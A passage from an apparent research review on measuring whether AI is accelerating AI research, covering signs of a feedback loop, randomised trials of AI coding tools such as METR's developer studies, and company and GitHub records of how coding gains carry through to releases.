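A strong loop would be much easier to spot. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI does all the research and efficiency takes 4.5 months to double the first time. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the third takes 2.6 months. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

A sudden change in pace should also show up quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and tested it on simulated benchmark scores. When they doubled the rate of capability growth partway through a simulation, the method could detect the change about three months later. Detection was 27% faster when all the simulated models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The method doesn't identify the cause of a change,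 so it can't distinguish a loop from a burst of spending. A sudden doubling is also far easier to detect than the slow start of a loop just above the threshold.

Li and colleagues give a formula for how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell whether they are arriving at a constant rate or faster and faster. Their model assumes that improvements arrive at random times. For a loop as strong as the one in Chan and colleagues' example, with each improvement adding 10% to efficiency, the formula gives about 29 improvements at an error rate of 5%. By then efficiency would have risen about 16-fold. If each improvement adds only 1%, the observer needs about 129 of them, but efficiency would have risen less than fourfold. Acceleration is easier to detect from many small improvements than from a few big ones, because chance delays average out.

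These numbers are optimistic because the observer in the model knows the original rate and sees every useful improvement when it happens. People outside an AI company see model releases and some papers, often months late.

Even clear acceleration wouldn't show how far it will go. Ord considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure stays finite at every date instead of shooting up to infinity at some point. The outcome depends on the returns to research at levels of capability nobody has reached yet, so measurements from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

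### Signatures worth looking for

A rising curve is weak evidence of a loop, so it makes more sense to look for changes that a loop would cause and the other explanations mostly would not. Four changes are good candidates, though each can also appear without a loop.

One sign of a loop would be uplift that rises with each unit of capability. If three successive AI models, each five points above the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index, added 10%, 20% and then 40% to a company's research effort, the feedback would be getting stronger. Such evidence would be especially valuable because METR (2026), in a July note on the work by Cunningham and colleagues, calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

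Learning could produce a false positive. Staff get better at using agents, and companies build better tools around them, so the old model might also add more today than when it came out. A company could check by randomly assigning some of its researchers the older model and others the newer one over the same months. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability raises productivity.

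Counts of agent activity can't replace such a trial. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues note that this ratio doesn't estimate how much effective research labour the agents supply, and that OpenAI said computing power had grown at the same time.

Measuring growth with staff and computing power held fixed is the closest thing to a direct test, because it removes the effect of hiring and buying chips. Suppose the company with yearly doublings froze both. Three years later, its efficiency would be doubling only about every 24 months without any help from AI. It would be doubling every 17 months with Company X's feedback and every 7 months with Company Y's. Efficiency keeps growing in all three cases, so continued growth is not enough and the pace has to rise.

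Leading AI companies seem unlikely to freeze their inputs for three years, but one could give a single research team a fixed budget or adjust the figures for the inputs it added. Even with a fixed total, a company can change how it uses those inputs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Moving chips to a more productive use can speed up research even if the total stays the same, but only until the company finds the best split.

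A loop can repeat more often if its development cycles get shorter. Ord recommends that AI companies report the length of a cycle, called the generation time, especially for pretraining (the main training run on large amounts of data) and for the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers. He treats it separately from the doubling time, which combines the length of a cycle with the capability gained in it. A cycle that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it.

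Release dates are a poor guide to generation time. A company that starts releasing a model every three months instead of every six may be making half as much improvement each time. It may also have bought enough chips to train faster. In Burtsev's model, a shorter delay speeds up a loop that is already above the threshold but can't bring a loop above it. In the example with an R of 1.2, cutting the delay from six months to one raises the growth of a lead from 12.5% to about 18% a year. With an R of 0.8, the lead would fade even with the shorter delay.

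If agents double the amount of code but the company runs only 20% more useful experiments and finds only 5% more algorithmic improvements, most of the gain is lost at the later stages of the work. In a strengthening loop, the increases in useful experiments and algorithmic improvements would catch up with the increase in code, and the next model would benefit.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that could help track gains through a company. They include how researchers divide their time, how many there are, how the company uses its computing power, what share of research spending goes on computing power, and how much less of it is needed each year to reach a given test score. If people were spending less time writing code and fixing experiments while the computing power needed for a given score fell faster, that would be better evidence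 of a loop than either change alone.

Most of these figures can also change for unrelated reasons. A company may employ fewer researchers because it is short of money, and spending on computing power may rise because it is training a larger model. A rise in the number of experiments may come from trivial ones. Improvements in the next model can come from ideas that people had years earlier but couldn't test until they had more chips.

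Whether acceleration sustains itself also depends on how the AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI that can take over more research tasks from AI that does its existing tasks with less computing power. In the paper's model, self-sustaining acceleration with fixed staff and chips requires fast enough progress in both, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. A company whose agents kept taking over new kinds of research could therefore still fall short if the computing power they needed for existing tasks wasn't also falling.

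## Randomised trials of AI coding tools

Randomised trials give the most direct evidence on whether AI makes coding faster. They randomly assign who gets an AI tool, or which tasks a person may use it on. This matters because programmers who take up a new tool early may already have been faster. With enough people or tasks, the randomly assigned groups should be alike in everything except the tool, so AI is the likely cause of any clear difference in their results.

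The results so far range from programmers working more than twice as fast with AI to tasks taking 19% longer.

### Early trials of code completion

Sida Peng and colleagues published the first well-known trial in 2023. They asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave some of them GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool. Those with Copilot finished in 55.8% less time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls this a 55.8% increase in productivity, which understates the effect, because finishing in 55.8% less time means working about 2.3 times as fast.

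The task, writing a server, suited AI unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that most software work is nothing like it, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. The programmers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass, and they did not have to navigate an existing codebase or satisfy a reviewer.

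Zheyuan Cui and colleagues then tested Copilot on ordinary work, in field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. They gave randomly chosen developers access to the tool and counted the tasks they completed, as measured by pull requests. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the count by 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all. In a separate analysis, Cui and colleagues found that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

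These experiments were more realistic than Peng's, but they didn't give every developer the same task. Peng's programmers all built the same server, so less time could only mean faster work. At Microsoft, a developer with Copilot might open more pull requests by getting more done, or by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Other early trials also had to choose between a set task and real work. Elise Paradis and colleagues found that AI cut the time for a set coding task by about 21%, while Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues found a 55% rise in output on real work, counted in lines of code.

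None of these trials is known to have used a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They are good evidence that code completion helped many programmers, but they provide little evidence about coding agents, which came later and do a different job.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted both real tasks and a fixed measure. They recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old with 1.1 million lines of code.

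Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and split the larger ones so that each would take two hours at most. They then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on the task. Because the tasks were listed before they were assigned, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting the work into more pieces.

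On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for coding at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any fixes reviewers requested.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

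log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The forecast adjusts for how hard the task looked beforehand, and β measures the effect of AI. A β of about 0.174 means that AI multiplied the time by e^0.174, or 1.19.

After adjusting for task difficulty, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown could therefore have been barely noticeable, but a large speedup would be very hard to reconcile with these data.

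### A 40-point gap between belief and measurement

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, so their estimate was off by 39 percentage points, usually rounded to 40.

Outside experts predicted the effect of AI less accurately than the developers did. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who on average predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without), so they had a decent idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time.

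This error is a problem for any study that asks people how much AI helps them. In a later METR survey, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the error.

### Why AI might have slowed these developers

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The first is the developers' overconfidence in AI. Using it was optional, so they could have stopped if they had noticed it was wasting their time, but they kept using it because they believed it helped.

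Two more factors concern the developers' expertise. They slowed down more on kinds of task they already knew well, where AI had little to teach them. They also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking lines of code had to stay so that older software would keep working. A model new to the project would lack this knowledge.

The remaining two are the size of the projects and the unreliability of the models. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but the reduction was not enough to make up for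 the new work.

The evidence did not support several simpler explanations for the slowdown. It was about the same when Becker and colleagues measured time from the screen recordings instead of the developers' reports. The unfamiliar editor did not explain it either, since developers who used similar editors whether AI was allowed or forbidden still slowed by 24%. The 54 recordings checked showed only three cases of developers using AI when it was forbidden.

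It is unclear whether more practice would have helped. The only developer thought to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. But a second participant later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

One participant's experience shows how AI could slow a developer down. This developer, the sole active maintainer of a project with about a million lines of code, completed 19 tasks for the study, working on weekends. The agent kept failing to follow the project's conventions when it wrote tests, even with plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, so the developer had to keep checking and rewording the instructions. On tasks without AI, the developer simply wrote the code. One AI-allowed task took over four hours instead of the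 expected 30 minutes. Working with the agent was often more engaging than writing repetitive code by hand, which may be part of why it felt faster.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown to all AI coding, and say it would be consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial's setting only partly resembles AI R&D. Staff at AI companies are also experts working in large codebases of their own, which makes them more like METR's developers than like Peng's. But they also write many short, single-use programs for experiments, and the reasons for the slowdown mostly don't apply to those.

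### The follow-up in late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, developers listed their tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI.

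| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed (1 = same as without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

A negative number means tasks took less time. METR describes the result for the returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Some summaries have reversed the sign. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", when it had changed from 19% more time to 18% less.

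The intervals for both new estimates include zero. The estimates also don't fit well with the explanations for the first result. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where AI should have helped more, but their estimated saving was smaller. This may be chance, given how wide the intervals are, or the trial may have been missing the work on which AI helped most.

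METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

The biggest problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

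METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept random assignment. Some of the refusals may therefore be due to the lower pay rather than better tools, and the pay cut makes the two trials harder to compare.

Some developers also told METR that they found it hard to report their time when they worked on other things while an agent ran. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then checks the result for ten minutes. The task took 20 minutes of the developer's time, but 70 minutes from start to finish. If it would have taken 60 minutes by hand, using AI was three times as fast by the first measure and slower by the second.

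There were smaller problems too. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

### How withheld tasks hide a gain

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, seven take 3.8 hours each and the other three take one hour each. The total falls from 40 hours to 29.6, a saving of 26%.

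Suppose a developer has ten tasks but is unwilling to do three of them without AI, so submits only the other seven to the trial. The trial randomly assigns these seven to be done with or without AI, and correctly finds that AI cuts their time from 4 hours to 3.8, a saving of 5%. A larger trial would only estimate the same 5% more precisely, because tasks like the other three would still be left out before randomisation.

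Repeating the trial the next year could be even more misleading for a study of acceleration. Suppose a better model brings two more of the tasks down to one hour. The true saving is now 40%, but the developer withholds those two tasks as well. The trial again finds 5%, and it looks as if the new model made no difference. The same thing happens if the people who gain the most are the first to refuse to take part.

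Some of this selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks from the study because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, or because they were large, open-ended and awkward to write up. So the 19% slowdown may also leave out some of the work where AI was most useful, though METR's developers probably had less such work in early 2025.

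In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the tasks that developers did submit, looking for clues to how large the hidden gain might be. AI cut task time by about 6% over the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the other tasks. The developer who gained the most saved about 25%.

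TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the high end of what the trial had recorded. This gave an overall saving of about 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but the method can only extend patterns within the submitted tasks. If developers held back jobs that AI would have cut from 20 hours to two, the remaining data would not reveal savings of that size.

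METR has considered several ways around the problem, each with a drawback. Short, intense experiments with better pay might persuade more people to accept tasks without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but the work would be artificial, as it was in the earlier trials. METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would probably deter even more of the keenest AI users from taking part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

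### Trials published in 2026

The best new trial tested a coding agent on researchers instead of professional programmers. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers randomly chose 400 social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave them two months of access to Claude Code, starting in March 2026. They surveyed them and a control group over six months. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that the team recruited 1,208 quantitative researchers in the United States and Canada. Of these, 248 already used coding agents, and the team followed them separately.

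The researchers with Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They did not submit or post more papers, and their work scored no better on quality.

Six months is short for a social-science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers. Many people in the control group also used some AI anyway. For example, 42% of the group that received the tool used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Such a small difference in use could hide a larger benefit for those who changed how they worked.

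The researchers who had adopted agents by choice produced more research than the others, and an automated grader scored their work higher. Those randomly assigned to receive Claude Code showed neither advantage after six months, so at least part of the difference may come from who chooses to adopt such tools rather than from Claude Code itself.

This trial is closer to the later stages of the loop than most studies of programmers, because it measured research output rather than code. Researchers with agents started more projects but didn't finish more papers, as one would expect if agents mainly sped up the early, code-heavy part of the work. The result may not apply to AI companies, though, because social scientists don't train models, and an AI company can often tell within days whether an experiment worked.

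Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) examines an effect that task times don't capture. In a trial with 52 developers, AI help lowered scores on a test of how well they understood the material, except among those who used AI for explanations instead of having it do the work. If the understanding that made METR's developers fast comes from years of writing code themselves, heavy delegation could save time now but make people worse at checking AI's work later. A single small trial can't show how much this matters over several years.

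### Laboratory gains and workplace gains

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025, ten of them randomised. It expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's performance varies, so that task times and commit counts could be put on the same scale.

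The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, a typical programmer with AI would do better than about 63% of programmers without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, which would put a typical programmer with AI ahead of about 77% of those without it. It was 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Studies with a lower risk of bias also tended to find smaller effects, though that difference could be due to chance.

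Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, and they usually don't require knowledge of an existing codebase, so one would expect AI to do best on them. The measures used in workplace studies, such as commits and lines of code, may also be too noisy to detect real gains. Researchers have not agreed on an alternative. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures in the literature on AI assistants and productivity, and a typical study uses about five of them.

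Maier and colleagues also report that the average effect stayed stable as they added newer studies, even though models had improved a great deal. This is weak evidence that better models don't help. Their running average includes all the old studies, so it changes slowly. The kinds of study also changed over time, and a shift towards harder settings could have offset a gain from better models. Most of the studies also predate the wide use of coding agents.

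### What a trial of the loop would need

Nearly all these trials compare work done with AI to work done without it, using the tools current at the time. At best, they measure the uplift at one moment, but the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much the uplift rises as models improve.

Comparing METR's two trials doesn't isolate the effect of better models, because the pay, the mix of developers and the tasks people were willing to submit also changed. Any of these could have contributed to the swing from +19% to −18%.

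A better test would be the trial described earlier, which randomly gives researchers an older or a newer model over the same months. If it used three generations of models with the same software around each, it could also show whether each step in capability adds more than the last. Refusals might be less of a problem, since someone who won't work without AI may still accept a six-month-old model.

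*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closest to this design, although its participants were not programmers. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI for tasks such as analysing data or revising a financial report. Each additional year of model progress cut task time by about 8%.

That result measures the response to better models, which the other trials don't, but it can't show whether the response is growing. The calculation fits one constant percentage per year to all the models, so it would average out any acceleration. It also places the people without AI at the start of the timeline, in November 2022, so some of the 8% may come from having any model at all rather than a better one. Participants could only chat with the models, which helped them much less on tasks that required using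 other software.

One of Merali's findings suggests that improvements in models may not fully carry over to the people using them to develop AI. When the models worked alone, larger ones produced better work, but the quality of what people produced with their help did not improve from one generation to the next. People seemed to stop at a standard they considered good enough. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) found something similar in programming, in a study of 243 participants using models ranging from the small CodeLlama-7b to GPT-4o. Differences in the models' benchmark scores did not lead to proportional differences in programmers' productivity.

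A natural experiment offers some evidence on current models and real code. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a hard coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the pull requests of 297 such developers with those of 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

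The result is weaker evidence about productivity than the title suggests. These developers already merged about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A stronger model could save someone hours, or let them take on a harder job, without changing how often they accept their own work. Hua also compared the number of pull requests merged around six other model upgrades, and found that developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That makes a large jump in the first week unlikely, but it doesn't show what people do with a new model once they have learned its strengths.

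A proper trial would have to be large. Suppose the second model makes people 10% faster than the first, and the third makes them 20% faster than the second. If task times varied as much as in METR's first trial, detecting that the second step was bigger than the first with 80% probability would take roughly 7,000 tasks, divided equally among the three groups, compared with the 246 in METR's trial. The number is so high because the trial has to compare two speedups, each of which is uncertain.

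Task time alone would also be the wrong outcome to measure. Fixing the tasks in advance keeps the comparison fair but leaves out projects that people take on only because a better model has made them easy. To learn about AI R&D, a company would have to let researchers choose their own work after being assigned a model, then measure something closer to the goal, such as the number of algorithmic improvements that survive testing. It would probably also need to assign models to whole teams rather than to individuals. If half a team has the better model and produces twice as many pull requests, the other half may spend its days reviewing them, and part of the better model's measured advantage would come from slowing down the people without it.

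## Records of working teams and public code

Company logs and public repositories cover real work over months or years. They also record what happens after someone writes the code, so researchers can use them to measure how much of a gain in coding remains after review and reaches a release. Their weakness is that people choose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law limits how much faster coding can speed up a whole project. Suppose a team spends 30 of every 100 hours writing code. If AI doubles its coding speed, the same work takes 85 hours, and the team is 1.18 times as fast. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the work takes 73 hours, a speedup of 1.37. Even infinitely fast coding leaves the other 70 hours, so the speedup can never exceed 100/70, or 1.43. The general formula is:

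overall speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of time that goes into coding and k is how many times faster coding becomes.

The formula assumes that the other work stays the same. If AI-written code were harder to check and review took 30 hours instead of 20, even infinitely fast coding would give a speedup of only 1.25. If AI also helped with review, the limit would rise.

Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. The formula Kwa used for AI companies assumes instead that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, so it gives a higher estimate. For staff who spend half their time coding and become eight times as fast at it, Kwa's formula gives an overall speedup of 2.83 times, and Amdahl's law gives 1.78. Which estimate is more accurate depends on how well extra code can replace other work.

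### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code and later gave researchers its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses those records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

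The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not account for all of that increase, since everyone was also under pressure to raise the count. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. The main analysis included 451 developers who started using AI and 113 who never did, according to the logs. The non-users had the same target, so the subtraction removes any effect the target had on everybody.

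By this method, developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. By April 2026, their output had reached 1.46 times its earlier level. The later growth is less certain than the initial jump, because productive developers accumulate more AI-written code whether or not AI makes them productive.

He and colleagues conclude that AI raised the company's output by a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09. The higher figure assumes that AI also caused all of the increase shared by users and non-users, for example through better automated review. The true factor could also be below 1.5. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started using it, give average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. These methods probably understate a gain that grows over time, but their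 lower estimates show how much the result depends on the comparison.

The data cannot fully separate AI's effect from the mandate's. Output changed little when the mandate was announced, but the announcement led many people to start using AI. If some of them also began splitting their work into more pull requests in the same month, the estimate of AI's effect would include the increase.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. This is some evidence that developers were not simply splitting their work into more pull requests, which would have made each one smaller, although wordier AI code could also have contributed to the growth. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. Per developer, bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6 and new features by 2.1, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Bug fixes are real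 work, but the records do not show whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The weaker result in older repositories is consistent with the slowdown METR measured in early 2025 on projects about ten years old. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

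The coding agents were also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. For a software company with a generous budget, this may be worth the money. At an AI company with a fixed stock of chips, agents that needed so much more computing power for each extra change would leave less of it for experiments.

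### Who reviews the extra code

As the company hired and its developers sped up, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
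| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company coped mostly by having AI review the changes. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Two crude measures showed no obvious drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss outages, undiscovered bugs, and code that works today but will be hard to change later.

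That last problem may take longer to appear than the period these records cover. He and colleagues took their method from an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. That study is one of the stronger quasi-experiments (studies that imitate a trial by comparing similar groups without random assignment) on such tools. In those projects, AI sped up development in the short term and made the code more complex in the long term.

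### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the productivity gain from AI coding tools through every stage of software production. They combined the public work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with internal records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, showing who used Copilot. They identified users of other tools from traces in public code, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

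The data cover code completion, agents that work alongside a developer who watches and approves their edits, and agents that work alone and then submit a pull request.

Developers tend to try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, which can make the tool look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people who were using the same tools without the researchers' knowledge. However, any other change between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

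The table gives the estimated increase 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool.

| Output | Code completion | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
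| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The paper's best-known result, that AI raised coding activity by about 180% but releases by only 30%, comes from the last column. That column adds up estimates from different groups of people, some of whom adopted code completion in 2022 and others agents in 2025. Nobody measured the same developers through all three stages. The agents that work alone can't publish a release, so the 30% comes from the other two columns.

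Demirer and colleagues checked for bias from busy periods by looking at developers who adopted either of two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had a burst of activity that faded within weeks. Among developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, the increase in commits settled at 23%, some of which may be a real benefit of the tool. Even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the 109% increase from agents would remain.

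The 180% is an average of individual percentage changes, which gives people who write little code a lot of weight. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. The total amount of code therefore rose by less than 180%.

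The estimate for releases is weaker than the one for commits. It includes only the small minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. The increase was 29% for users of Claude Code and close to zero for users of Codex and of Copilot's interactive agent.

A count of releases can also understate progress. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if AI doubles the number of improvements in each. Commits vary in size too, and Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that those made with an agent's help were larger than those people made alone. Some of the drop from 180% to 30% may therefore come from changes in what a commit or release contains.

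### How the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Extra code is worth little if nobody has time to organise, review and publish it. How much it is worth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Kwa's formula assumes a value of one. Demirer and colleagues get the best fit to the code-completion figures with a value of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With their other fitted number, the model becomes:

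gain at the next stage = (0.75 × gain at this stage^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that figure, the formula predicts that files will rise by a factor of 1.54 (the measured factor was 1.51), commits by 1.30 (1.36), pull requests by 1.19 (1.11), projects by 1.13 (1.14) and releases by 1.09 (1.10).

Even if code completion had produced an unlimited number of lines, the same formula would predict only 9.4% more releases, so the tools of 2022 had already provided nearly all the gain possible from faster writing alone.

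This limit is stricter than Amdahl's law because the model fixes the human effort at each later stage, whereas under Amdahl's law the team can spend the hours it saves on the remaining work. Real teams can move some of their saved hours this way, so the model probably exaggerates the bottleneck. The model also has two adjustable numbers and only five results to fit, so the good match is at most weak evidence for it.

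### More apps, no more users

If AI helps people finish more software, app stores should receive more of it, and they have. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps ended in early 2025, and a modest recovery followed.

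Total use of new apps did not increase. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be worse, or more apps may be competing for the same users. Competition for users matters less for AI R&D, because a research tool can be valuable to the twenty people at an AI company who need it without attracting a public audience.

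### Agents in open-source projects

Studies that follow projects instead of people find smaller effects. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source repositories before and after they adopted AI. Average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7, but many projects become less active as they age, so the fall is weak evidence of AI's effect. After accounting for earlier trends, the study found no reliable jump in commits when projects adopted AI and no significant change in the trend afterwards.

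This doesn't necessarily contradict the large increase in commits that Demirer and colleagues found. A developer with an agent may work on more projects, so their total output can rise even if their output per project doesn't.

Early use of agents was also limited. Raida found that in mid-2025 the typical popular project that used agents received only one or two pull requests from them in three months. In 42% of such projects, fewer than one contributor in twenty worked on those pull requests. A large gain for those few people would barely change an average over the whole project.

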